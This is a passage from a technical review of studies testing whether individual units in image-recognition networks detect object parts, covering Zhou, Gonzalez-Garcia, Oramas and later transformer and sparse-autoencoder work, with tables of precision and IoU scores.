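Zhou and colleagues used a survey instead of relying on the researcher's own impression. They chose scenes because it is unclear what counts as a part of an object for a network. People divide a face into eyes, nose and mouth, but a network might divide it differently and recognise it just as well. Scenes have more obvious components. The researchers removed labelled objects from each bedroom photograph for as long as the scene network still classified it as a bedroom, and the bed remained in 87% of cases.

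For each unit they took the 60 images with the strongest activation and cut each one down to the region where the unit's response exceeded a threshold, using the receptive field they had measured with occluders. This is the closest relative of the upsampled map among the main studies. It keeps the outline of the bright patch and discards the gradations inside it. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then did three things:

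- They named the theme that the 60 cut-outs had in common, in their own words.
- They marked the cut-outs that did not fit it.
- They assigned the theme to one of six groups: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes.

To catch careless work, Zhou and colleagues mixed in three images that barely activated the unit, and a worker had to reject these before submitting.

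A unit's precision is the share of its cut-outs that fit its name. In the scene network's last pooling layer, a unit named "legs" reached 96%, "lamps" 84%, "pool table" 70% and "shrubs" 54%. About 60% of the units in each layer exceeded 75%, or 45 of their 60 cut-outs. Units for simple elements and colours were more common in early layers, and units for objects and scenes were more common in later ones.

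Units classed as parts were more common in the object network than in the scene network, with a peak around convolution 4, but they made up no more than about 12% of the units in any layer of either network. At pooling 5 the object network had 15 units for dogs and others that workers named "wheel", "head" and "legs".

In the scene network, 115 of the 256 units at pooling 5 did not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues suggested that training had left these units incomplete, or that they represent textures or parts that complement the objects. The other 141 detected objects in a broad sense that includes grass, floor, sky and water.

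The number of units per object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object occurs in an annotated collection of scenes, and at 0.84 with how often it was the most useful object for telling scenes apart. This supports the view that training produces such units because they help with the task.

The survey is much weaker evidence about what a unit misses, since it covers only the unit's top sixty images out of about 200,000, or 0.03%. Zhou and colleagues' own results suggest that units can miss a good deal. The scene network had nine units for people at different scales or doing different things, and six lamp units, each of which was for a particular type of lamp and so was not a lamp detector in the sense used here.

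Using cut-outs also assumes that the pixels that decide a unit's activation lie under the bright patch. Workers saw only that region, so they could not have noticed if any decisive pixels lay outside it.

### Checking the names against outlines

Zhou and colleagues then tested the named units on the SUN database, a set of 8,220 scene photographs in which people had outlined and labelled the objects. They reported average precision and the Jaccard index, which is another name for IoU. Their eight illustrated examples are:

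| Object | AP | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Bed | 81.1% | 24.6% |
| Mountain | 47.6% | 11.3% |
| Building | 47.2% | 14.6% |
| Billiard table | 42.6% | 3.2% |
| Sofa | 36.2% | 10.8% |
| Washing machine | 34.4% | 3.2% |
| Fireplace | 22.9% | 5.3% |
| Wardrobe | 12.7% | 4.2% |

The two scores for bed can differ without contradiction because AP depends on the order in which a detector ranks its candidates, while IoU depends on the exact area it marks. Zhou and colleagues do not specify whether they ranked whole images or individual pixels, but the gap can arise either way.

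Suppose first that AP was calculated by ranking images. If the unit responds more strongly to every image with a bed than to any without one, AP is 100%, whatever the shape of the bright region. IoU is only 25% if that region covers a quarter of each bed and nothing else, or if it covers each whole bed plus a surrounding area three times the bed's size.

If average precision (AP) was computed by ranking pixels, it could be much higher than intersection over union (IoU). Suppose a bed covers 100 pixels and the threshold keeps only the 25 strongest responses, all on the bed. IoU is then 25%. AP also counts the weaker responses below the threshold, so it can exceed 80% if most of the next 75 pixels in the ranking are on the bed too.

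The bed unit therefore finds beds well but outlines them poorly, as expected from a grid of 6 by 6 cells. Zhou and colleagues called the performance of many units "very high" and took it as strong evidence that the units detect those objects. That conclusion is reasonable for beds but hard to defend for wardrobes. The billiard table's IoU of 3.2% means the marked region was about thirty times too large, about thirty times too small, or mostly in the wrong place. None of the eight examples is a part, so the check does not support names such as "legs" or "wheel".

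### Units as ready-made part detectors

Other researchers soon applied the idea. Telling bird species apart often depends on small details of the beak or wing, and labelling these parts by hand is expensive. In *Part Detector Discovery in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Simon, Rodner and Denzler (2014) asked whether a network trained on ImageNet already contained detectors for such parts.

Simon and colleagues considered a unit's own map at pooling 5 too coarse and used its gradient instead. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) had computed how much a small change in each pixel would alter a class score. Simon and colleagues did the same for the sum of a unit's 36 map cells, which gives a map at the full resolution of the photograph. They fitted clusters to the large values in this map and took the centre of the main cluster as the unit's location.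 For each of 15 annotated bird parts, they then chose the unit whose location was closest to the part on average.

The average error on new photographs was 16% of the diagonal of the box around the bird, or 32 pixels for a box with a 200-pixel diagonal, compared with 18% for an earlier method. The method used only five units to locate all 15 parts. Unit 208 was the best match for the beak, crown, forehead, nape, throat, breast and both eyes. Since the method gives one location per unit, it put the left eye, the right eye and the beak at the same point. Unit 208 is better described as marking the head region, and Simon and colleagues noted that parts and units need not match one to one.

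Simon and Rodner (2015), in *Neural Activation Constellations*, dropped the part annotations altogether. They called units "implicit part detectors" and cited Zeiler and Fergus as having shown that inner outputs "can often be linked to semantic parts of common objects". One of their illustrations is a unit whose map is bright over the heads of birds and dogs. For each unit *p* they computed the gradient map

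*m*(*x*, *y*) = ∂(sum of the unit's map cells) / ∂(pixel at *x*, *y*)

and took the pixel with the largest absolute value as the unit's location. This pinpoints a pixel, but it answers a different question from the activation map. It shows where a small change would affect the unit most, and a faintly active cell counts as much in the sum as a strongly active one. Mahendran and Vedaldi also found that gradient pictures, like deconvnet pictures, depend little on which deep unit one selects at a given position. A sharper map is not automatically a more faithful one.

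Many units respond to background, so Simon and Rodner had to decide which to keep. They assumed that real parts hold a roughly constant arrangement, or constellation. If *μ* is a unit's location in a photograph, *a* the object's centre and *d* the unit's usual offset from that centre, they chose the units and offsets that minimise the sum over all photographs of

‖*μ* − *a* − *d*‖².

The model keeps a unit that always responds just above and in front of a bird's centre, because its position error is small. A unit that responds to leaves does so in a different place each time, so the model drops it. The model allows for five views of each class, such as front and side, with ten units per view. It isn't given the centres, so it estimates centres, offsets, views and units in turn until the selection stops changing.

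Simon and Rodner then cropped squares around the ten most frequently chosen units' locations and classified the bird from these crops together with the whole photograph. The results for 200 species were:

| Network | Whole photograph only | With crops at random units | With crops at constellation units |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 52.2% | 60.3% | 68.5% |
| VGG19 | 71.9% | 79.4% | 81.0% |

The method was useful, but its accuracy is weak evidence that the units detect parts. Randomly chosen units raised accuracy by about 8 points in both networks. Some of that gain may come from close-up views of the bird, especially as the method also used a crop around the whole bird. Choosing units by constellation added another 8 points with AlexNet but fewer than 2 with VGG19. A unit qualifies if it has a consistent position relative to the bird's centre, whether or not it responds to anything a person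 would call a part.

Simon and Rodner acknowledged that their units do not necessarily detect a specific part of a specific object and may mark interesting points on many kinds of object. They also listed as a limitation the assumption that each unit corresponds to one part, and proposed combining several units to locate parts more accurately.

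## The test against annotated object parts

The early studies named units after their strongest responses and rarely counted what the units missed. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016), Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari counted these misses using photographs in which people had outlined wheels, ears, torsos and other parts. They treated every unit as a possible detector for every part and scored the results with average precision (AP). Even with a good deal of help, only about a third of the parts had a passable detector.

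### Turning a unit into a detector

The outlines come from PASCAL-Part, which adds part labels to the photographs of PASCAL VOC, a standard object detection benchmark. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues merged labels that differ only in position, such as front-left and back-left car wheels. They dropped parts that average 15 pixels or less across or have only about ten examples. This left 105 parts across 16 kinds of object. They then drew a box around each outlined instance.

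The network was an AlexNet that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs and then to detect the objects in PASCAL VOC. It received one object at a time, cropped with a little background and stretched to a fixed size. For each unit and each crop, the procedure was:

1. Find every peak in the unit's activation map. Each peak counts as a detection, however weak, and its activation is the detection's score.
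2. Draw the cell's theoretical receptive field as a box around the peak. At convolution 5 this is a square 163 pixels wide.
3. Move and resize the box with a regressor, a formula fitted to examples.
4. Where several boxes overlap heavily, keep only the strongest.
5. Count a box as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a labelled part is at least 0.4, and as a false alarm otherwise.

The regressor is there because a unit may respond to a part reliably without being centred on it. If a unit always peaks at the bottom of a wheel, a fixed shift upwards and a fixed reduction in size turn its field into a good wheel box. Each pairing of a unit and a part has its own regressor. Its input *γ* is a list of 11 numbers: the two coordinates of the field's centre and the nine activations in the 3 by 3 block around the peak. The horizontal shift is a weighted sum *w* · *γ*, and three more weighted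 sums give the vertical shift, the width and the height. To fit the weights, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues took the peaks whose centres fell inside a labelled part and minimised

sum over peaks of *a* × (*t* − *w* · *γ*)²,

where *t* is the correct shift or size and *a* is the activation, so that strong responses count for more.

They also looked for groups of units that detect a part together. A group's detections are all the detections of its members. With 256 units there are 2²⁵⁶ possible groups, far too many to try, so they used a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate solutions by selection, recombination and random change. It started with 200 random groups of about five units each, ran for 100 generations and favoured groups with a high AP. Ten runs for car wheels from different starting points all gave an AP close to 39.4%, so the search was stable.

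### What the boxes contribute

At convolution 5, the best single unit for each part has a mean average precision of 6.1% when the box is the raw receptive field. Regressing the box raises this to 19.0%, and using groups of units raises it to 24.2%.

The raw fields failed mostly because they are too large. A part that lies inside a 163-pixel square reaches an IoU of 0.4 only if it covers 40% of the square. A square part would have to be at least about 103 pixels wide, in a crop only 227 pixels wide. A wheel 60 pixels across has an IoU of at most 0.14, however reliably the unit responds to it. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that raw fields could detect only large parts, such as a cow's torso or the body of a bottle. Zhou and colleagues measured smaller fields with occluders, and a box of that size, say 66 pixels wide, could match square parts from about 42 to 104 pixels wide.

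The increase to 19.0% shows that many peaks have a consistent relation to a part, although neither the receptive field nor the highlighted area around the peak gives the part's extent. But the regressor can also add information that the unit does not encode. The table gives the AP with regression for some of the parts that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues report individually.

| Part | Best unit, convolution 1 | Best unit, convolution 5 | Best group, convolution 5 |
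|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle body | 73.0% | 81.0% | 87.3% |
| Cow torso | 43.1% | 65.2% | 78.8% |
| Horse torso | 48.7% | 65.2% | 72.3% |
| Bicycle wheel | 14.2% | 57.1% | 63.2% |
| Cat head | 16.8% | 53.9% | 59.1% |
| Person head | 6.6% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| Horse leg | 6.3% | 23.4% | 33.0% |
| Cat ear | 1.9% | 17.5% | 20.3% |
| Horse ear | 0.9% | 6.1% | 6.6% |
| Person foot | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Mean of all 105 | 9.0% | 19.0% | 24.2% |

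A convolution 1 unit responds to an edge or a colour within 11 by 11 pixels, so it cannot detect a bottle's body, yet with regression it scores 73% on that part. The photograph is cropped to the bottle, the body fills most of the crop, and the regressor's input includes the peak's position. The regressor can therefore learn to put a large box near the middle whatever the unit responded to. Without regression, convolution 1 units scored zero on large parts such as torsos.

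The gain in score from convolution 1 to convolution 5 is thus a better guide to what a deep unit has learned than its score alone. The gain is 8 points for bottle bodies and 52 for people's heads. The comparison is rough because the layers differ in their number of units and in the number of cells that can produce false positives. Still, the person-head unit is probably the best single-unit part detector in the table. The genetic algorithm found no better group and returned that unit alone.

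Small parts tend to have lower AP, and the correlation between a part's AP and its average share of the object's area is 0.7. The scoring rule partly explains this. If a box has the right size but sits *d* pixels to one side of a part *w* pixels wide, the IoU is (*w* − *d*)/(*w* + *d*). An error of 16 pixels, the spacing of the cells at convolution 5, gives an IoU of 0.76 for a part 120 pixels wide but only 0.30 for one 30 pixels wide, which counts as a miss. Large parts also have more predictable positions in a crop, which helps the regressor.

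The size of a part does not fully explain its score. Bicycle wheels, motorbike wheels and people's heads cover only about 20% of the object but reach an AP of around 60%. Coarse spacing is also only one of the problems for small parts. The best unit for cat eyes scores 10.8% at convolution 3 and 4.3% at convolution 5, although the cells are 16 pixels apart in both layers.

Groups help because their members cover different appearances of a part. Combining the same number of individually best units gives a mean AP of 18.8%, slightly worse than the single best unit, since these units tend to detect the same instances and add false alarms. Of the units that the genetic algorithm chose, 57% were not among the individually best. Pooling all 256 units gives a mean AP of only 9.2%.

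### How many parts have a detector

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues say a part "emerges" if the best group at convolution 5 has an AP above 30%. By this standard, 34 of the 105 parts emerge, mostly large ones such as torsos or distinctive ones such as wheels. They call this number modest, given all the assistance.

They also report recall, the share of a part's instances that a detector finds. For 71 parts, the group finds more than half of the instances. False alarms account for the gap between 71 and 34. Suppose the photographs contain 100 cat ears and a group marks 300 boxes, 60 of them on ears. Recall is then 60%. If the correct boxes are spread evenly through the ranking, one detection in five is right at every point, and the AP is 60% × 0.2 = 12%. High recall is also fairly easy to reach in this test, because every peak counts as a detection, an average group has 19 members, and the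 regressors have given the boxes a plausible size.

The 30% line is arbitrary. A detector that finds half the instances of a part, with 60% of its detections correct throughout, scores exactly 30%, but few people would say it responds to most instances and to little else. Of the 27 parts whose scores Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues list, 14 have a group above 20%, 10 have one above 30% and 6 have one above 50%. Only 7 have a *single* convolution 5 unit above 30%, which is the figure relevant to whether one unit detects a part. The result also depends on which parts are included. An earlier version of the paper counted 34 out of 123 parts, or 28%, and leaving out tiny and rare parts raised the share to 32%.

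Readers have drawn different conclusions from the same numbers because so much depends on the cutoff for counting a unit as a part detector. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues present the numbers as a correction to earlier optimism. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) cites their work for the observation that part detectors do emerge, and reports confirming it.

Most of the other choices favour the units. The crops remove the background, where a wheel unit might respond to plates or coins. The network had trained on these photographs, and the regressors learned from the same photographs that supplied the scores. A formula with 11 weights can easily overfit a part with only a dozen examples. However, one choice works against the network. A group only pools its members' detections, so it cannot represent a part that is indicated by two units responding together. It also cannot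 weight the responses of many units, as Long and colleagues did when they located cats' eyes and noses. The test is therefore better evidence about single units, and small sets of them, than about whether the layer as a whole represents parts.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues repeated the group search on other networks to see whether training or depth made a difference.

| Network | Task | Mean AP of groups, last convolutional layer |
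|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Detecting objects | 24.2% |
| AlexNet | Classifying ImageNet photographs | 23.2% |
| AlexNet | Recognising scenes | 18.1% |
| AlexNet, without ImageNet training | Detecting objects | 18.2% |
| VGG16 | Detecting objects | 26.1% |
| VGG16 | Classifying ImageNet photographs | 22.1% |

Depth alone makes little difference, since VGG16 scores slightly below AlexNet when both are trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. The task matters more, and the scene network scores lowest, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that it had fewer units that detected parts than the object network.

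### Ten overlays for every unit

PASCAL-Part does not label some object parts, such as car door handles, so a unit that detected door handles perfectly would look useless in this test. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore ran a second study, in which people looked at each unit and said what it responded to.

For each of the 256 units at convolution 5 and each of the 16 kinds of object, an annotator saw the ten crops of that object that activated the unit most. The crops showed the upsampled activation map in a different style, dark except where the unit responded, with a green square marking the peak. If the annotator judged that the bright areas covered the same thing in at least seven crops, they named it and classed it as a part, background or something else.

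For an average object, 7% of the units (18 of 256) matched a part, 3% matched background such as grass or road, and 10% matched something else, such as colours, textures, pieces of a part or combinations of several parts. For 78% of the units, the annotators saw no common theme. Since each object has its own set of ten crops, a unit can match different things for different objects. One matched wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that it responds to some pattern that people have no name for. (All three parts are where the object meets the ground, which may be what the unit responds to.) Other units were more consistent, such as one that matched wheels on several kinds of vehicle.

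Only two annotators took part, and each judged half the objects. On one object that both judged, they gave the same answer 79% of the time. This agreement is moderate, because most answers were "no" and two people answering at random in the same proportions would agree about 62% of the time. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues describe it as high.

People found matching units for 59 of the 105 annotated parts, compared with 34 using AP. Only 24 parts had a match by both methods, so 35 had a match only according to people. The human criterion is much easier to meet because only seven of a unit's ten strongest crops need to show the part. AP covers every instance in the dataset, penalizes false alarms and requires an accurate box.

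Ten parts passed the test when scored by AP but not when judged by people. Four were animal torsos, four were sides of vehicles, such as the left side of a bus, and the other two were the body of a bottle and the stern of an aeroplane. People named backs and bellies instead of torsos. They also named almost 30 parts that PASCAL-Part lacks, including the spokes and hub of a bicycle wheel and the neck and shoulder of a bottle. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that the network tends to detect smaller, more localised parts.

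The overlays could have produced that preference, because a bright spot at convolution 5 can be much narrower than the image region that caused it. If a unit responded to a horse's whole torso, the spot might still cover only the belly, and an annotator could name only what was visible. The horse-torso scores can't resolve this either, because even edge units score well on horse torsos. Occluding the rest of the torso would show whether the unit's response depends on it.

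### Removing units and hiding parts

To find out which units influence the network's decisions, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues ablated the convolution 5 units one at a time and recorded the average drop in the score for the correct class:

*δ* = average over the class's images of (original score − score without the unit).

They called a unit discriminative for a class if its *δ* was more than twice the standard deviation of *δ* over all 256 units. Each class had 9 discriminative units on average. The 16 classes had 105 different discriminative units in total, so they shared few of them.

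The figure of 9 is weak evidence by itself, because the definition guarantees a small number. If the drops were noise with a bell-shaped distribution around zero, about 6 of the 256 units would meet it. Removing units in groups gives better evidence. The average score with all units present was 69.2. It fell by 48.6 when the researchers removed the discriminative units and by 28.8 when they removed all the others, roughly 247 units. A handful of units has more influence on a class than the rest of the layer combined, though the rest also matters considerably.

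Combining these results with the annotators' answers shows what the influential units respond to.

| Annotators' answer | All units | Discriminative units |
|---|---|---|
| A part | 7% | 40% |
| Another concept | 10% | 30% |
| Background | 3% | 4% |
| No common theme | 78% | 18% |

Units that match a part are almost six times as common among the discriminative units as in the layer overall. About 4 of the 9 discriminative units for a class match a part, but the other 14 or so of the layer's 18 part-matching units have little effect of their own on that class.

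In a separate experiment, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues blacked out one part at a time in the photographs and measured the drop in the class score. Wheels were the only important part of bicycles. Doors and wheels mattered most for cars, and windows mattered most for buses. Torsos mattered a lot for horses and cows but less for cats and dogs, perhaps because photographs of pets are often close-ups and the torsos of dogs vary by breed. Blacking out a part leaves its outline visible, so the network could still have used the part's shape. The drops may therefore understate how much some parts matter.

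The drop in score correlated at 0.65 with the part's AP, which Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues take as support for the idea that networks learn the parts they need. But the drop correlated at 0.87 with the part's size, as one would expect when a larger part means more missing pixels, and AP correlated with size as well. These three correlations are enough to work out the link between importance and AP among parts of equal size. The partial correlation is

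(0.65 − 0.70 × 0.87) / √((1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.87²)) ≈ 0.12.

Rounding in the published figures could change this somewhat, but it would stay small. Most of the apparent link between a part's importance and its detectability therefore comes from the part's size. Ablating units supports the idea better, since it does not depend on how many pixels a part covers.

### Why inspection had looked so favourable

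Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues offer two explanations for the more optimistic claims of earlier work. One is that researchers such as Zeiler and Fergus looked at only a few strong activations. The part counts support this, because the annotators also saw only the top images and found 59 parts, while the full dataset supports only 34.

The other explanation is that the units that drive the network's decisions match parts more often than the rest, so someone who looks mainly at those units overestimates how often the whole layer does. This would explain a general feeling among people who use these networks better than it explains the published studies, because Zeiler and Fergus chose their units at random and Zhou and colleagues surveyed whole layers. Zhou and colleagues' survey largely agrees with the later count. In their object network, parts made up at most about 12% of the units in any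 layer, compared with 7% per object in the later count. Much of the optimism came from how others, such as Simon and Rodner, cited these results.

Some researchers had doubted the assumption at the time. *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs* (2015) objected that methods for recognising bird species relied on single filters to detect parts, and looked instead for recurring patterns of activity across many units.

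### Other criteria and newer networks

No one appears to have repeated the PASCAL-Part test exactly on a newer network. The closest comparison, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019), used the same labels with a looser standard. It merged the labels for six kinds of animal into a few large parts, such as the head with its eyes, ears and nose. It kept each unit's strongest 0.5% of responses, enlarged them to regions of the image, and counted an image as a match if a region's IoU with a part exceeded 0.2. An average AlexNet unit matched its best part in 35% of images, and an average VGG16 unit in 50%. These rates are much higher than the 7% from the human study, but four or five merged parts cover nearly the whole animal, so a broad patch almost anywhere on the body has a good chance of matching one.

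*Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (2018) includes a test of ResNets that needs no boxes. If a unit always responds to the same part of a bird, the distance from its peak to the bird's head, back or tail should vary little between photographs. The standard deviation of this distance was 14.0% of the image diagonal for VGG16 and only slightly lower for the deeper ResNet-50 (13.3%) and ResNet-152 (13.5%). In an image 224 pixels wide, that is more than 40 pixels, even though the test used only the 20 images that activated each unit most strongly. Some variation is unavoidable because birds change pose, so even a perfect head detector would move relative to the tail.

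Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people understood 767 units in nine networks, including ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. Transformers divide an image into patches and compute a list of numbers for each, and a unit is one position in that list. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then had to pick which of two new images would activate it more. They were right about 80% of the time, where chance was 50%. They did no better on the newer networks than on GoogLeNet, from 2014. Accuracy fell sharply when the two new images produced less extreme activations. The task did not test whether units detect parts, but the results confirm on modern networks that a unit's top images make it seem clearer than it is over its whole range of activations.

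Research on transformers has increasingly moved away from single units. *Understanding Self-Supervised Pretraining with Part-Aware Representation Learning* (2023) tested whether a patch's full list of numbers identifies a part, and found that most networks trained without labels retrieved parts better than one trained with them. Other researchers use sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a layer's responses as a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues had people rate features and raw units without knowing which was which. Raters found features easier to interpret at every layer, and one feature responded consistently to the foreheads of various animals.

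In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched autoencoder features to labelled attributes of birds, such as a striped belly. For all four types of autoencoder, groups of up to three features matched better than the best single feature, much as the genetic algorithm's groups had outscored single AlexNet units. The researchers then edited photographs to change one attribute and checked whether the matched features responded. For one type of autoencoder, larger feature sets matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. The PASCAL-Part score also measures matching, so a high AP does not show that the part itself causes the response.

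This question is more pressing for transformers. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict a bird's attributes from the responses at one part of its body. With DINOv3, a recent transformer, responses at the wing predicted attributes of the head almost as well as responses at the head did. The difference between the right part and the wrong one grew when the network processed each part in isolation, so correlations between the parts of real birds cannot fully explain the result. The classifiers used all the numbers at each location, so the experiment did not measure single units. But the result means that a response located exactly on the head may carry information about the rest of the bird, which comparing boxes cannot detect.

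## The synthetic flower test and the "saliency-like" remark

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues traced the early optimism about part detectors to the images and units people had looked at. Oramas and colleagues suggested a different cause, the blur of the maps themselves. They also built a test with synthetic images of flowers, where the pixels a good map should mark are known in advance. Upsampled maps located those pixels less accurately than sharper displays did, but the test had no human participants, so it does not show that blur leads people to see parts.

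### A brief and tentative suggestion

Oramas and colleagues make the suggestion while comparing upsampled maps from a deep layer with a sharper display they had developed. They describe the rough upsampled maps as "saliency-like" because such maps make the network seem to attend to more of the image. They add that this may be why Zhou and colleagues, who inspected activations by eye, saw a focus on "semantic" parts.

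They take the argument no further and refer readers to Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues for a fuller discussion, but the explanations given there do not involve blur. *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Models Visually* (Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars, 2019), a two-page summary of the work, repeats the flower scores but not the remark. Arguing from example pictures is normal in this field. The 2023 survey *FICNN* found that most visual methods for interpreting networks offer only qualitative examples.

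The idea is still plausible. Suppose a unit responds to the dark curve where a tyre meets the road, but in each of its top images a blurred spot covers most of the wheel. A viewer looking for a common theme would say "wheel", but might have said "dark curve" with a finer map.

### How the flower test works

Nobody knows for certain which pixels a network used in an ordinary photograph. Oramas and colleagues reduced this uncertainty with an8Flower, a set of computer-drawn plants whose classes differ in only one respect. They rendered a 3D model of an eggplant from 40 angles, took five crops of each picture and rotated each crop by five angles, giving 1,000 images per class. In the first version, six classes differ only in the colour of the flower. The second version adds six classes with the same colours on the stem, so the network has to detect both the colour and the part that has it. Every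 image has a mask marking the part that distinguishes its class.

They trained a small network on each version and made heatmaps in two stages. The first stage chooses the units that matter for each class. It reduces each unit's response to an image to one number, the overall strength of its map. If *x* is the list of these strengths for an image, *w* the list of weights for a class, and *l* is 1 when the image belongs to that class and 0 when it does not, the method minimises

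sum over images and classes of (*w* · *x* − *l*)²,

while the absolute weights for each class may add up to no more than a fixed limit. The limit pushes most weights to zero and leaves a small set of units. On other datasets, removing the chosen units hurt classification more than removing random ones, so the selection does find units that the network relies on.

The second stage displays the chosen units. One option is to upsample their activation maps. Another is guided backpropagation, a variant of the deconvnet that also blocks the backward signal wherever the forward pass produced a zero. Oramas and colleagues developed a version of guided backpropagation with one change. Layers that move their filters several cells at a time leave a grid pattern in the picture, so the method resamples the signal and moves one cell at a time on the backward pass.

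To score a heatmap, they cut it off at a series of thresholds, computed the IoU between each remaining region and the mask, and took the area under the resulting curve. Only a map that is uniformly bright on the part and dark elsewhere can reach 100%. If the part is a disc, the thresholds run evenly from 0 to 1, and the map fades linearly from the disc's centre to zero at its edge, the score is 33%. The best map with this linear fade is 1.5 times as wide as the disc and scores 44%, while one six times as wide scores 19%. Soft edges and excess width both lower the score, so a score near 20% is less poor than it looks.

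### What the scores show about position

The table gives the average score and the spread over five splits of the data. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ combine many units' maps into a coarse heatmap to explain a class score. Their "guided" versions add the fine detail of guided backpropagation.

| Display | Colour of one part | Colour and part |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampled activation maps | 16.8 ± 2.63 | 16.1 ± 1.30 |
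| Grad-CAM | 17.5 ± 0.25 | 14.8 ± 0.16 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 15.6 ± 0.57 | 14.6 ± 0.12 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 19.9 ± 0.61 | 19.4 ± 0.34 |
| Guided Grad-CAM++ | 19.6 ± 0.65 | 19.7 ± 0.27 |
| Deconvolution with guided backpropagation | 21.3 ± 0.77 | 21.9 ± 0.72 |
| Oramas and colleagues' display | 22.5 ± 0.82 | 23.2 ± 0.60 |

Every sharp display beats every coarse one. Upsampling is most usefully compared with the two deconvolution displays, because all three choose units the same way. Replacing upsampling with ordinary guided backpropagation adds 4.5 points on the first version and 5.8 on the second. Repairing the grid pattern adds only 1.2 and 1.3 more, which is not much larger than the spreads.

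Upsampling thus makes the maps measurably less accurate in position, but the scores reflect faithfulness only imperfectly. The mask marks where the information about the class lies, and the network need not use all of it. One petal is enough to show the flower's colour, so a map that correctly marked the single petal the network relied on would get a low score.

Sharp displays may also have an unfair advantage. Nie and colleagues showed that such displays can reproduce the structure of the image whatever the network has learned. A display that only traced the visible shapes of the plant might do fairly well on this test, and the comparison includes neither a plain edge detector nor an untrained network. Oramas and colleagues reply that their display also highlights uniform areas where colour distinguishes the classes, which an edge detector would leave dark. This is a fair point, but they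 support it only with examples.

They also covered the parts of real images that each display ranked most relevant and measured the change in the network's confidence. This tests faithfulness more directly, but they report only that their display and ordinary guided backpropagation differed by 2% on average, and give no result for upsampled maps.

The later paper *A Protocol for Evaluating Model Interpretation Methods From Visual Explanations* (Behzadi Khormouji, 2023), co-written by Oramas, uses the same unit-selection method but replaces the deconvolution display with Grad-CAM. It chose Grad-CAM because it measures a unit's influence on the prediction and had proved more reliable in earlier checks. The resulting picture is coarser but more closely linked to the network's decision.

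### How well blur explains the part labels

The suggestion only partly fits Zhou and colleagues' study. Their workers saw hard-edged cut-outs based on measured receptive fields, not a soft glow. The cut-outs were still coarse, so a worker could have mistaken a small pattern for the larger thing around it. But the study's main claim was about whole objects, and workers classified few units as responding to parts.

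Blur can also lead viewers to name a whole object when the unit detects only a part. At AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, the spot from one active cell might fit inside a dog's head. After the next pooling layer, the same response can produce a patch three times as wide, which could cover the head and much of the body. A viewer would then say "dog", even if the unit responded only to the head. But the spot from an isolated cell can also be narrower than the region that caused the response.

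Three comparisons suggest that blur is not the main reason why people give units meaningful names.

The first comparison is between Zhou and colleagues' two networks, which had the same architecture, almost the same measured receptive fields and the same display. Workers still found more objects in the scene network and more parts in the object network. Blur was equal in both, so it cannot explain the difference.

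The second is between layers of one network. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) automatically matched the units of a VGG16 trained on scenes with labelled regions. Units matched 28 kinds of object and 25 parts in one layer, and 51 kinds of object and 22 parts two layers later. Both layers have grids of 14 by 14 cells, so upsampling blurs them equally. The increase in kinds of object must come from something else, such as what the units respond to or the growth of their receptive fields.

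The third comes from Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, whose annotators looked at soft upsampled maps and still found no common theme for 78% of the units. If blur alone made people see parts, these annotators should have seen many more.

Blur could still influence *which* name a unit gets. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, showed that the way a map looks affects how people judge it. They showed Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet-50 to 90 people as heatmaps, contour lines or plain masks, with 30 people per style. Each trial showed one map at nine display settings, and participants selected the versions that captured a given object well. When a map's overlap with the object (IoU) rose by 0.1, people accepted about 0.8 more heatmap versions but only 0.4 more mask versions. They apparently discounted the fainter areas of a heatmap, which they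 could not do with a mask.

People also accepted maps that spilled over the object more readily than maps that covered too little of it. Such viewers could easily accept "wheel" as the name for a highlighted area that also covers the bumper. The effect should be weaker for Zhou and colleagues' cut-outs, which resemble masks, than for Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' soft overlays. But the participants already knew which object to look for, so the study did not test whether blur changes the names people come up with themselves.

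### Two rival explanations

One rival explanation is that units can look more specialised than they are when only their top images are shown. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) examined 15 units of GoogLeNet that earlier work had labelled as bus detectors. Between 72% and 97% of images *without* a bus also produced a positive response in these units. Someone who saw only the images with the strongest responses would have missed this, however sharp the activation maps were.

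The other is that the units are selective to some degree. The same bus units responded, on average, 2.4 to 6.2 times as strongly to images with a bus as to images without one. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), people saw images that strongly activated a unit and then picked which of two new images would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time after seeing artificial images made for the unit, and more often after seeing natural ones, compared with 50% by chance. They had evidently recognised something the unit responds to, though not necessarily a part with a name.

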